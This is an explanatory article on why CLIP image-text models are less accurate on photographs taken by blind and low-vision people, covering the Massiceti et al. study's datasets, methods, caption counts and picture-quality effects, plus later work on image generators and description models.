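# Why CLIP is less accurate on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people: the study by Daniela Massiceti and colleagues

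## How the study measured CLIP's accuracy on blind and low-vision people's images

CLIP is a family of AI models that match images with text. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021, and developers have since built CLIP into many other systems. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024) tested 25 versions of CLIP on pictures taken by people who are blind or have low vision (BLV people). On average, the models were 15 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on pictures from the web.

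Daniela Massiceti and four of her five co-authors were then researchers at Microsoft Research; the fifth, Samuel Wills, was at the World Bank. They posted the paper in November 2023 and published it at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2024.

The gap matters partly because developers use CLIP, often with its trained parameters unchanged, in systems that locate objects, caption pictures or analyse video, and to assemble training data for other models. A weakness in CLIP can therefore pass into products whose makers never tested for it. Massiceti and colleagues counted more than 24 million downloads of three OpenAI versions by October 2023. Massiceti said in a talk about the study, *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, that the figure was 75 million by June 2024.

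Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use image recognition for everyday tasks, some of them safety-critical, and often cannot check the answer by looking. Newer assistive apps reply through a chatbot, but mistakes are still common. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed BLV people who used such an app and found that 22.2% of its answers were incorrect. The participants still rated its descriptions 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

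### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a word or phrase into an embedding of the same length. Both are trained on a large set of image-caption pairs, mostly from the web. For each batch of pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that each picture's embedding moves closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions in the batch. After enough pairs, a photograph of a mug and the word "mug" have similar embeddings.

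The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, it is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a picture, a program embeds the picture and every label on a list, computes the cosine for each label, and returns the label with the highest value. This is zero-shot classification: nobody has shown the model example pictures for the labels beforehand.

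Suppose someone photographs a mug and the list holds three labels. If the scores are 0.27 for "mug", 0.21 for "wallet" and 0.18 for "keys" (all scores here are invented), the answer is "mug". The study also applies a softmax, which converts the scores into shares that add up to one, but this keeps their order and so doesn't change the answer. In a darker photograph, the scores might be 0.22, 0.23 and 0.18. The answer would then be "wallet", even with a margin of only 0.01, because the method cannot abstain. Adding a fourth label, "cup", with a score of 0.28 for the first photograph would change that photograph's answer to "cup", and the test would count an error if the dataset's label is "mug". Accuracy therefore depends on the competing labels as well as on the image.

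### The four datasets

Two of the study's datasets come from BLV people. For the first, *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) asked BLV people to film their own belongings with an iPhone app. They chose video because a blind person is more likely to capture the object in a moving shot than in a single photograph. The dataset holds 3,822 videos, about 2.7 million frames, of 486 objects. It came from 77 people, but the researchers report 67 because they merged contributors who had only one object each. "Clean" videos show an object alone, and "clutter" videos show it among other things. Each person typed a name for the object before filming, and that name became the label. Administrators checked that the object was visible and the name was appropriate, but they apparently didn't check the spelling.

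The second dataset is VizWiz-Classification, which Bafghi and Gurari (2023) introduced in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*. They started from 39,189 pictures that blind people had sent to remote helpers to learn what was in them. They searched each picture's five captions for category names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web photographs, and kept a picture only if a chosen category appeared in at least two captions. Three crowdworkers then marked the categories they could see, and the majority decided. This left 8,900 pictures in 200 categories. The selection removes pictures in which sighted captioners could not make out the object, so the dataset is probably somewhat easier than the photographs a real app receives.

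For comparison, Massiceti and colleagues used MS-COCO and Open Images, two collections of photographs from the website Flickr. Researchers commonly use both to train and test vision models, and Massiceti and colleagues regard them as typical of the data used to train models like CLIP. They drew on 5,000 validation pictures from MS-COCO, and took validation and test pictures from Open Images only if a person had confirmed the labelled object.

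| Dataset | Who took the pictures | Labels | Origin of the labels | Random guess among all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT | BLV people, on request | 486 | Typed by each contributor | 0.2% |
| VizWiz-Classification | BLV people seeking help | 200 | ImageNet categories | 0.5% |
| MS-COCO | Flickr users | 80 | Fixed list of common objects | 1.25% |
| Open Images | Flickr users | about 20,600 | Fixed list | 0.005% |

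### The 25 variants

A CLIP variant is one trained version of the model, defined by its architecture and its pre-training data. The study covers 25 variants with five sizes of image encoder. From smallest to largest encoder, ten variants use ViT-B/32, seven use ViT-B/16, six use ViT-L/14, one uses ViT-H/14 and one uses ViT-g/14. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. The pre-training data are OpenAI's unreleased set of 400 million image-text pairs and versions of three open collections, LAION, DataComp and CommonPool.

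Massiceti and colleagues write in the main text that these datasets contain 80 million to 3.8 billion pairs, but the full list in their supplement includes datasets as small as 1.4 million. Five of the 25 variants were trained on fewer than 80 million pairs. Researchers use models trained on so few pairs mainly to study training data. The 15-point average therefore gives variants that few developers would put in a product the same weight as variants that developers download millions of times.

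### The test procedure

Massiceti and colleagues wanted to compare datasets, whereas researchers usually compare several models on one dataset. Raw accuracy would have been useless for this because, as the table shows, a random guess among all labels is 250 times more likely to be right on MS-COCO than on Open Images. The number of pictures per label also varies, from 4 to 1,311 in VizWiz-Classification, so a few common labels would dominate an overall average.

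Their solution was to set many small quizzes of the same shape, a method they borrowed from research on learning from few examples:

1. Draw *N* labels at random from the dataset.
2. For each of these labels, draw *M* pictures at random.
3. Have the CLIP variant assign one of the *N* labels to each picture.
4. Repeat for *T* such tasks and average over all *T* × *N* × *M* answers.

*T*, *N* and *M* are the same for every dataset. Massiceti and colleagues do not state the values for this first comparison, but they give *T* = 50, *N* = 20 and *M* = 100 for a later run of the same set-up. Those values make 100,000 answers per dataset, which fits the 80,000 to 100,000 images they report for the first comparison. If *N* was also 20 in the first comparison, a random guess would have been right 5% of the time on all four datasets.

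These totals count draws, and many draws repeat a picture. The average picture must have been drawn at least nine times from VizWiz-Classification, which has only 8,900 pictures, and at least sixteen times from the MS-COCO portion, which has 5,000. Each time, it came with a different list of labels. ORBIT has far more frames, but they come from a few dozen people. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are therefore a poor guide to how well the result would hold for new photographers.

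### The result

The 25 CLIP variants averaged 66.5% accuracy on the two web datasets and 51.5% on the two BLV datasets, a difference of 15.0 percentage points.

The gap was smallest, at 6.7 points, for the largest architecture, ViT-g/14, which was trained on the two-billion-pair version of LAION. It was largest, at 22.8 points, for a ViT-B/32 model trained on the medium DataComp set of 14 million pairs. All eight variants with a ViT-L/14 encoder or larger are among the ten with the smallest gaps, so scale seems to help. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, one of the three versions counted in the download figures, has the fifth-largest gap of the 25.

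Unexpectedly, the three variants with the least training data (1.4, 3.8 and 12.8 million pairs) rank in the middle rather than at the bottom. A likely reason is that these models also score poorly on web pictures, which leaves less room for a difference. A small gap in percentage points is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is high on both web pictures and those taken by blind and low-vision people.

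### What the comparison isolates

The study's design does not show that the 15-point difference in accuracy comes from who took the photographs, because the datasets also differ in which objects they show and in how people named them. The fixed procedure equalises the number of labels in a task, but it does not control for how easily those labels can be confused with each other.

ORBIT's contributors named their own objects, and the labels include "my keys", "house keys" and "set of keys", as well as "cup again", "apple wath" and "my braille displat". Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues designed the ORBIT benchmark to account for this. Each task contains only one person's belongings, so a model has to tell "my keys" apart only from that person's other things. The CLIP study instead draws from the pooled labels of the whole dataset.

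Massiceti and colleagues don't say whether near-duplicate objects could appear in the same task. For a later test, on disability objects, they specify that each competing label must come from a different cluster of similar objects, but they mention no such rule for the first test. The 486 objects fall into 122 clusters. If there was no such rule, a random draw of 20 objects would contain, on average, at least one pair from the same cluster, however the objects are spread. In practice it would contain more, because a few clusters (remote controls, keys, wallets, canes) are very large. Some of these pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a kettle and a toaster, but a model could separate others, such as "tv remote" and "television remote control", only by luck.

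The standard test very probably included misspelled object names. Massiceti and colleagues contrast the later run with colour and material words with embedding "the raw ORBIT object labels", which implies that the standard test used the names as typed. The misspellings may have reduced accuracy only modestly, since "my braille displat" was among the five disability objects that the models recognised best.

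Other features of the labels could instead shrink the gap. MS-COCO photographs often show several objects, and a draw of 20 labels includes a quarter of its 80 classes. A picture drawn for "cup" may well contain a table that is also on the list, and the authors do not explain how they scored an answer that was true but not the expected one. Marking such answers wrong would lower the web score. VizWiz-Classification has the same problem, since more than a third of its pictures carry two or more labels, and its categories include both "cup" and "coffee mug".

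Two further results suggest that labels do not explain the whole gap. In the later test with the cluster rule, which also used lists of 20, CLIP's accuracy on everyday objects in ORBIT was 58.9% in clean frames and 50.9% in clutter. Both figures are below the web average of 66.5%, although Massiceti and colleagues did not rerun the web datasets under the same rule. The other result comes from Bafghi and Gurari, who tested 100 image classifiers, none of them CLIP, on ImageNet and on blind photographers' pictures, using ImageNet categories for both. All 100 were at least 15 points less accurate on the blind photographers' pictures, and the best fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. These classifiers had trained on ImageNet itself, which gave them an advantage there that CLIP does not have. The size of their drop therefore does not apply to CLIP, but CLIP is probably also less accurate on the blind photographers'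 pictures.

A controlled comparison would need BLV and sighted people to photograph the same objects under the same labels. One such dataset, TEgO, existed before the study, but it covers only 19 objects and has one blind and one sighted photographer. Without a larger dataset of this kind, the safest reading is that CLIP does worse on BLV people's data as a whole, including their pictures, the objects they photograph and the words they use for them. This first test cannot separate how much each contributes to the 15-point gap.

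Massiceti and colleagues call their figures a worst-case estimate of how well CLIP would work in an assistive app, because they used the models exactly as released, with no tuning and no example pictures. A developer who adapts the model, for instance by few-shot classification, may get better results. But accuracy in practice could also be lower than the study's figures, because the test is easier than daily use in other respects. The correct answer is always on a short list given to the model, and nearly every picture shows the object in question. Someone who points a phone at a kitchen shelf has no list to offer and may miss the object entirely.

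## Disability objects and the captions CLIP learned from

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people photograph some objects that rarely appear in web pictures, such as guide canes and braille devices. CLIP's failures on these objects, if it has them, could explain part of the 15-point gap. Massiceti and colleagues tested CLIP on such objects using ORBIT, a dataset of videos that BLV people made of their own belongings. They then searched the captions of three pre-training datasets for the objects' names.

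Three annotators sorted the 486 objects in the ORBIT dataset into 55 disability objects, which assist blind and low-vision (BLV) people, and 431 everyday objects. They marked 42 of the disability objects as exclusive, meaning that only BLV people use them. The sorting was imprecise. The exclusive list includes hearing aids, a dictaphone and "dog poo", and the everyday objects include two white canes, one misspelled as "white came". These errors make the groups more alike, so they are more likely to have narrowed the measured difference than to have created it.

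### The paired test

The test uses the same kind of 20-label task as the comparison of datasets, but only one object in each task, the target, supplies the pictures. For every disability object, Massiceti and colleagues did the following:

1. They set one task with the disability object as the target and a second with an everyday object as the target.
2. They filled the other 19 places in each task with everyday objects, each from a different cluster of similar objects.
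3. They drew 100 frames of each target and had the CLIP variant choose among the 20 names.
4. They repeated this five times, with new wrong answers and a new everyday target each time.

This gives 5 × 55 × 100 = 27,500 frames of each kind for each of the 25 variants. The set-up makes the disability objects somewhat easier to identify, because CLIP has to distinguish a braille notetaker from things like phones and keyboards, but never from another braille device.

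| Target | Clean frames | Cluttered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday object | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability object | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Exclusive disability object | 36.5% | 22.6% |

CLIP was 17.1 points less accurate on disability objects than on everyday objects in clean frames, and 25.1 points less accurate in cluttered frames. For exclusive objects, the gaps were 22.4 and 28.3 points.

In the text of the paper, Massiceti and colleagues give gaps of 21.1 and 25.3 points for the clean frames, but these figures match the averages of the clean and cluttered gaps. The mistake remains in the version published at CVPR, and it understates the effect of clutter. They write that clutter widens the gap by a further 3 to 4 points, but their table shows increases of 8 points for disability objects and about 6 for exclusive ones. Clutter probably widens the gap because a cluttered frame also shows other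 objects. If a cane stands next to some shoes and "shoes" is on the list of possible answers, a model that recognizes shoes better than canes will tend to answer "shoes".

As in the first comparison, the margins of ±0.1 points on these percentages are too narrow because they seem to treat all 687,500 answers (27,500 frames times 25 variants) as independent, although there are only 55 disability objects, many of them canes. Suppose accuracy varies from object to object with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure, but some objects do far better than others). The margin for 55 objects would then be about ±8 points. A gap of 17 points would still be larger than that margin, but too uncertain for its decimals to be meaningful.

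Variants with more training data or larger encoders were generally more accurate on both kinds of object, but the gap between the two kinds stayed roughly constant. The paper's later regression on picture quality, which estimates a separate penalty for exclusive objects in each variant, suggests that more data narrows the gap somewhat for smaller models. Between the 80-million-pair and two-billion-pair versions of LAION, the penalty fell from 35.9 to 26.5 points for ViT-B/32 and from 34.1 to 24.5 for ViT-B/16, but rose from 23.5 to 25.8 for the larger ViT-L/14. No variant came close to being equally accurate on both kinds of object.

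Disability objects, however, can explain only a small part of the 15-point gap between BLV and web pictures. They make up 11.3% of ORBIT, and none of the 200 categories in VizWiz-Classification, the other BLV dataset, is a disability object. If CLIP recognised them as well as everyday objects, its accuracy on ORBIT would rise by about 0.113 × 21.1 = 2.4 points, and its average over the two BLV datasets by about 1.2 points. This estimate is rough because the two tests have different rules, but most of the gap must have other causes. Even so, CLIP's errors on canes matter more than its average accuracy to someone looking for a cane.

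### How the caption count works

Massiceti and colleagues wanted to know why more training data had not closed the gap between object types. They examined the roughly 4.1 billion captions in LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B rather than the images, which would have taken far more computation to search.

A program extracted noun phrases, such as "green bench", from the captions. It kept a phrase only if WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, classifies its noun as a physical object. The researchers then grouped ORBIT's objects by kind and listed synonyms for each kind. They began with two synonyms per kind but found so few matches for disability objects that they raised the number to as many as 16. They then counted the matches, including partial ones, and divided by the number of synonyms.

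For LAION-2B, the calculation is:

- disability objects: 70,939 matches / 222 synonyms = 320 per synonym
- everyday objects: 1,550,043 matches / 312 synonyms = 4,968 per synonym
- ratio: 4,968 / 320 = 15.5

The paper reports that captions mention disability objects less often than non-disability objects, by a factor of 15.6 in this dataset, 16.8 in LAION-400M and 16.5 in DataComp-1B. The counts it prints for LAION-400M give 16.5 rather than 16.8. It summarizes the difference as about 17 times.

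### What the counts measure

According to a breakdown in the paper's supplement, 17,620 of the 18,326 disability matches in LAION-400M come from one cluster, glasses. Its synonyms include "glass", "frame", "optical" and "spec", so it will have picked up picture frames and drinking glasses, and "glass" is also on the everyday list. Guide canes account for 21 matches, braille readers for 4 and digital book readers for none. Without the glasses cluster, the LAION-2B ratio would be about 370 instead of 15.5. Massiceti and colleagues do not make this point, but by their figures the headline ratio greatly understates how rarely their search found objects specific to blind people.

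These small numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, they probably count distinct phrases, although the paper describes them as the total number of times the synonyms appeared. If they were totals, LAION-400M would contain the phrase "man" 3.5 million times but "car" and "vehicle" together only 23,000 times, which is hard to believe. The growth from LAION-400M to LAION-2B also suggests distinct phrases. The disability count rose 3.9-fold, close to the 3.8-fold rise in distinct noun phrases and well below the 7.1-fold rise in all noun phrases. If so, "white cane" adds one to the count whether it occurs in one caption or fifty thousand, and the table doesn't show how many captions mention a guide cane.

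The published search pattern also mishandles compound nouns. It accepts any number of adjectives followed by a single noun, so it would find "white cane" but split "guide cane" into "guide" and "cane". The actual program may have been more lenient, since the paper gives "park bench" as an example of a phrase it would extract. But the results suggest that it missed many compounds. "Phone charger" and "charging cable" together have 2 matches in LAION-400M, and measuring spoons and cups have 10. Most of the disability synonyms are compounds, whereas many of the everyday ones are single words such as "bag" or "bed". Missing compounds therefore makes disability objects look rarer than they are, while the glasses cluster makes them look more common. The count can't establish that guide canes (21 matches) are rarer in captions than pencil cases (33).

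The ratio also depends on the divisor. Adding a rare synonym to the disability list barely changes the number of matches but lowers the average per synonym, and the researchers added many. Dividing by kinds of object instead (13 disability clusters and 110 everyday ones) lowers the LAION-2B ratio to 2.6 with glasses included and raises it to about 60 without them. Web captions very likely do name braille notetakers rarely, but the figure of 16 or 17 depends too much on these choices to measure how rarely.

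### Does scarcity cause the errors?

The explanation is plausible because CLIP learns names only from captions. It also fits a later result in the study. With five example pictures of each object, the models recognised disability objects in clean frames almost as well as everyday ones. The image encoder can evidently tell these objects apart, so zero-shot CLIP probably lacks the link between the picture and the name.

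A caption count alone cannot show that scarcity causes the lower accuracy, because the two groups of objects also differ in other ways. Canes are thin and fill little of a frame, and several disability labels are product names, such as "victor reader stream" (a talking-book player). If scarcity were the main cause, the rarest disability objects should be recognised worst, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Victor Reader Stream and the liquid level indicator, which warns when a cup is nearly full, are among the five worst-recognised objects and have almost no matches in LAION-400M. But a braille display is among the five best, although the whole braille cluster has only 4 matches, and a dictaphone is among the five worst, although its cluster has 40. This is a weak test because it covers only ten objects and the count is faulty. A better test would compare frequency and accuracy object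 by object, or train two otherwise identical models with and without extra captioned pictures of canes.

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* that the accuracy of models like CLIP varies greatly from one visual concept to another. Uneven recognition is therefore not limited to disability objects.

Massiceti and colleagues also observe that LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but less than four times as many distinct ones, and suggest that it mostly contains more of the same. But the number of distinct phrases grows more slowly than the total in almost any body of text, so this difference does not show that LAION-2B is unusually repetitive.

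CLIP itself may help keep rare objects out of training data. Dataset builders often use it to discard image-caption pairs that do not seem to match, as LAION-400M's builders did. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, point out that such filters often remove data from marginalised groups. A CLIP model that has not learned to recognise a braille notetaker will give a correctly captioned photograph of one a low score, so the photograph may be left out of the next model's training data.

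### Three older systems built on CLIP

Massiceti and colleagues then tested whether systems that contain CLIP share this weakness. They chose the five best-recognised and five worst-recognised objects of each type, 20 in all, and used nine frames of each object, six of them cluttered. The three systems they tested were all from 2022 and newer ones have long outperformed them, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

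OWL-ViT draws a box around an object that the user names. Its developers added box-drawing layers to CLIP's encoders and trained the combined model further on detection data. It located 6 of the 10 everyday objects in all nine frames, but did so for only 3 of the 10 disability objects. When it put the box in the right place, its average confidence was 0.016 for disability objects and 0.084 for everyday ones. Its confidence in wrong boxes averaged 0.008 for both. An app that hides low-confidence boxes would therefore hide many correct boxes around disability objects.

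CLIPSeg uses CLIP's encoders unchanged to mark the pixels that belong to a named object. Its average confidence inside the correct box was 0.22 for disability objects and 0.43 for everyday ones. In cluttered frames, it was also about twice as likely to mark something else when the named object was a disability object, although the margins of error overlap because there were so few objects.

The difference was starkest for DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI trained using CLIP's image embeddings. The researchers put each object's name into two prompts, one with the name alone and one that placed the object in a scene, and DALL-E 2 generated four pictures for each prompt. Annotators judged 74 of the 80 pictures of everyday objects correct, but only 18 of the 80 pictures of disability objects. None of the "guide cane" pictures were correct, and they tended to show ordinary walking sticks.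 DALL-E 2 drew random patterns of dots for a braille display, and books or rivers for "Victor Reader Stream".

These tests show that several systems handle the same objects poorly, but they don't show that CLIP is the cause. The developers of OWL-ViT and DALL-E 2 also used their own training data, in which guide canes may have been just as rare.

### Newer generators and the scores that rate them

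CLIPScore, one of the most common automatic scores for image generators, is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the generated image and its embedding of the prompt. If CLIP does not recognize an object, the score may be inaccurate for images of that object.

In July 2025, Microsoft Research posted an unpublished position paper by Johnson, Hamna and colleagues, including Massiceti. *To Make Text-to-Image Models that Work for Marginalized Communities* argues that the usual way of validating scores such as CLIPScore, by comparing them with people's preferences, does not work for rare concepts. Few hired annotators know enough to judge a picture of a braille device. Researchers also need a range of good and bad pictures to test whether a score ranks them properly, and such a range is hard to get for rare objects. Citing this work, Thieme and colleagues write that CLIPScore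 and other common measures often penalise authentic assistive devices and reward wrong ones, such as a braille display shown as a sheet of paper.

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, including Massiceti, later measured how often newer image generators depict such devices correctly (*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, 2026). They held workshops with ten BLV people in the UK and turned their comments into checklists. A guide cane, for example, must be a long straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. A member of the research team then applied the checklists to 50 pictures of each device from five generators, including DALL-E 3 and GPT Image-1. Of these pictures, 40% of the guide canes were acceptable, but only 8% of the braille notetakers. The guide-cane result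 is a clear improvement on DALL-E 2, which produced no valid ones, though the two studies used different criteria.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, apply the same checklists. It accepted 44% of the canes and 20% of the notetakers. Its verdicts on notetakers agreed with the human ones 82% of the time, but rejecting every picture would have produced 92% agreement. The human had rejected about three quarters of the notetakers that GPT-4o accepted. GPT-4o agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters.

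GPT-4o's own checklist for a notetaker required a display "for visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind person. The workshops also revealed preferences that no photograph could supply. Real notetakers may have either a standard or a braille keyboard, but participants wanted pictures to show the braille one. The workshop-based checklists match the majority view on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers derived them from discussions of those same pictures, and participants disagreed with each other about a third of the pictures.

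Evidence on CLIPScore itself comes from pictures of disabled people. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 images with 17 models and grouped them by appearance. The three groups in which wheelchairs or blindfolds were common had the highest average CLIPScores for prompts that name a disability (0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the others). Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a wheelchair is visible and deafness is not. The high score for the group with blindfolds is more informative, because blindfolds are a cliché and blind people do not normally wear them.

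*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) trained separate models on ratings from three disability organisations, one of which represents people with vision impairments in Kenya. These models agreed with the organisations' ratings of new pictures significantly better than CLIPScore or untrained chatbot judges did. However, each organisation's ratings came from one designated person, and the method needed about 300 ratings to work reliably.

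## How picture quality and the wording of labels affect accuracy

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people often cannot check a picture before they send it, so more of their photographs are blurred, tilted or badly lit. These quality issues could explain more of CLIP's 15-point accuracy gap than disability objects, which account for about one point. Massiceti and colleagues estimated how much each issue lowers CLIP's accuracy. They also tested whether CLIP recognises an object as well when the label describes its material as when it describes its colour.

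### Estimating the cost of each issue

VizWiz-Classification and the clean videos in ORBIT, which show one object alone, come with labels for quality issues. Because one picture can have several issues, Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each issue while holding the others constant. For instance, a phone camera keeps its shutter open longer in dim light, so dark pictures also tend to be blurred. If the researchers had simply compared dark pictures with well-lit ones, they would have attributed errors caused by blur to darkness.

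They ran the same kind of task as in the comparison of datasets and recorded whether each answer was right. After removing repeated pictures, they had 93,698 frames from ORBIT and 6,764 pictures from VizWiz. For each of the 25 CLIP variants, they then fitted this model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = α₁ + β₁*X* + α₂*D* + β₂*DX*

Here *p* is the probability that the variant names the object correctly. *X* is a list of ones and zeros that records which issues the picture has. *D* is 1 for an exclusive disability object (one that only BLV people use) and 0 for an everyday object. The fitting procedure chooses the α and β values that make the model's predictions best match the actual answers. VizWiz has no disability objects, so its model leaves out the last two terms.

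Because the first formula keeps *p* between 0 and 1, the same change in *z* can change *p* by different amounts. Suppose the β for blur is −0.5 (an invented value). A variant that is right 60% of the time on sharp pictures would fall to 48% on blurred ones, but one that is right 95% of the time would fall only to 92%. Massiceti and colleagues therefore report marginal effects instead of the β values. A marginal effect is roughly the change in *p* when an issue is present and everything else in the model stays the same, averaged over all the pictures. The product *DX* is an interaction term, which allows an issue to lower *p* by more, or less, when the picture shows a disability object.

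### What each issue costs

| Quality issue | Share of ORBIT frames | Effect in ORBIT (points) | Share of VizWiz pictures | Effect in VizWiz (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 33% | −11 | 38% | −1 |
| Viewpoint (rotation) | 16% | −9 | 17% | −8 |
| Occlusion | 13% | −9 | 2% | −14 |
| Lighting | 4% | −23 | 9% | −8 |
| Framing | 59% | +4 | 55% | −1 |

The effects are averages over the 25 variants. More training data did not remove them. The variants trained on LAION-2B, one of the largest datasets, were still 3 to 12 points less accurate on images with viewpoint issues and 8 to 19 points less accurate on images with occlusion.

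Bad framing unexpectedly raised accuracy in ORBIT, probably because of how contributors filmed. They held the phone close to the object and then moved it away, so the early frames cut off part of the object but show it large. In VizWiz, where people took single photographs, bad framing lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Newer models also seem to do better when the camera is too close than when it is too far away. For *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 13,413 videos in which visually impaired volunteers asked about what they were filming. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o's answers averaged 2.92 when the camera was too close and 2.36 when it was too far away. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 2.73 and 2.48. The comparison with ORBIT is loose, because the key detail was unrecognisable in both groups of videos.

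Blur lowered accuracy by 11 points in ORBIT but hardly at all in VizWiz, where its effect was statistically significant for only 6 of the 25 variants. A likely reason is that VizWiz-Classification excludes pictures that sighted captioners could not make out, which removed the blurriest ones.

The two lighting figures are not directly comparable. For ORBIT, Massiceti and colleagues combined pictures that were too bright and too dark into one category. For VizWiz, they estimated the two effects separately, and the 8 points are the sum of about 3 for overexposure and 5 for underexposure. Accuracy therefore drops by about 5 points when a picture is only too dark. Poor light also affects other tasks, such as ranking the objects in a scene by importance. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) compared a ranking model's results on 50 hand-picked low-light pictures with those on its full test set. On pictures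 from VizWiz, the ranking score fell from 0.79 on the full set to 0.63 in low light.

The regression controls only for the issues on its list and, in ORBIT, the type of object, not for the individual object or the photographer. If someone with a dim living room happens to own things that CLIP often misidentifies, those errors will show up as an effect of lighting. This matters most in ORBIT, which has few contributors. The missing controls also make the reported significance levels, like the study's other margins of error, too optimistic.

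Even so, a rough estimate is that picture quality accounts for 5 points of the 15-point gap, or a third. Multiplying each loss by the share of pictures with that issue and adding the results gives about 7 points for ORBIT's clean frames, leaving out framing, and about 3 for VizWiz, which average to 5. The true contribution is probably smaller, because web photographs have some of these faults too, and nobody labelled them for this study.

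### Disability objects in poor pictures

In this regression, exclusive disability objects are 29 points less likely to be recognised than everyday objects when the picture has no faults. In the example Massiceti and colleagues give, occlusion lowers accuracy by 9 points for everyday objects. The interaction term adds 2 points for disability objects, so their accuracy falls by 7. A partly hidden cane would then be 36 points less likely to be recognised than an everyday object in a picture without faults. The authors conclude that quality issues typically harm disability objects no more than other objects.

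That conclusion does not hold for the variants that developers use most. The average of +2 depends on four smaller variants with large positive values, and the interaction is negative for 13 of the 25. In all three OpenAI versions, occlusion lowers accuracy more for disability objects, by an extra 5 points for ViT-L/14, 6 for ViT-B/16 and 15 for ViT-B/32. Similarly, the blur interaction averages about zero over all the variants but is negative, by 1 to 8 points, for each of the eight with the largest encoders. By contrast, the viewpoint interaction is positive in every variant, perhaps because a cane looks much the same at any angle.

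Lighting is the exception that Massiceti and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the problem as overexposure, but their lighting category combines overexposed and dark frames. Bad lighting lowers accuracy by about 23 points for everyday objects and by about 16 points more for exclusive disability objects. However, only 205 frames of disability objects have a lighting issue, and they may come from just a few videos, since an average ORBIT video has about 700 frames. The 16-point figure is therefore not reliable, but the extra loss is a reason to test more canes in poor light.

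### Several issues in one picture

Massiceti and colleagues write that the effects are cumulative, so that accuracy on a picture with two quality issues falls by the sum of the two losses. Their regression cannot test this because it has no term for two quality issues together. The losses also cannot always be added. For a badly lit disability object they total 29 + 23 + 16 = 68 points, but CLIP's accuracy on everyday objects in clean frames was only about 59% in the paired test, so it could not fall that far.

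A later study of four newer models, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), does include such terms. The researchers, who presented it at the CHI conference in 2026, first surveyed 86 BLV people in the United States who use AI to describe pictures. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Respondents thought framing and blur harmed the descriptions most. The error they encountered most often was a correct description that left out something critical, such as the brand or flavour. One respondent's app had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic.

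The researchers then selected 1,859 VizWiz pictures of household products. Of these, 729 had no quality issue and 1,130 had at least one. At least three of five crowdworkers had still been able to describe each picture. Four researchers recorded the product, brand and variety, and judged 7,436 captions without knowing which model had generated them. A caption counted as correct only if it gave all the recorded details and contained no serious error.

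| Model | No quality issue | At least one | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The contrast is somewhat sharper than in daily use, because the researchers removed even mildly distorted pictures from the clean group. But they also dropped pictures where even they could not identify the product, so the worst photographs are missing.

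Garg and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with terms for blur, framing, rotation and every combination of the three. With all four models pooled, blur lowered the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by 88%, bad framing by 85% and rotation by 80%. The losses in percentage points were much smaller. For GPT-4.1 alone, the regression gives an accuracy of 98% with no issue, 79% with blur and 83% with bad framing. Rotation was the mildest issue for GPT-4.1 but the worst for Molmo, which identified only 34.5% of products in pictures whose only fault was rotation.

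Garg and colleagues found that a second issue in a picture usually reduced accuracy less than it would have alone. Their regression predicts 70% accuracy for GPT-4.1 on pictures with both blur and bad framing. Without the term for the combination, the same coefficients would give 24%. A statistical model without such a term, like the one used for CLIP, can therefore be badly wrong about accuracy on pictures with several issues.

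However, this finding is about odds and does not always hold in percentage points. Compared with its accuracy on clean pictures, GPT-4.1 was about 20 points less accurate on pictures with only blur and about 9 points less accurate on those with only rotation, but 41 points less accurate on pictures with both. Only 75 pictures had exactly this combination, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the second fault is harmless.

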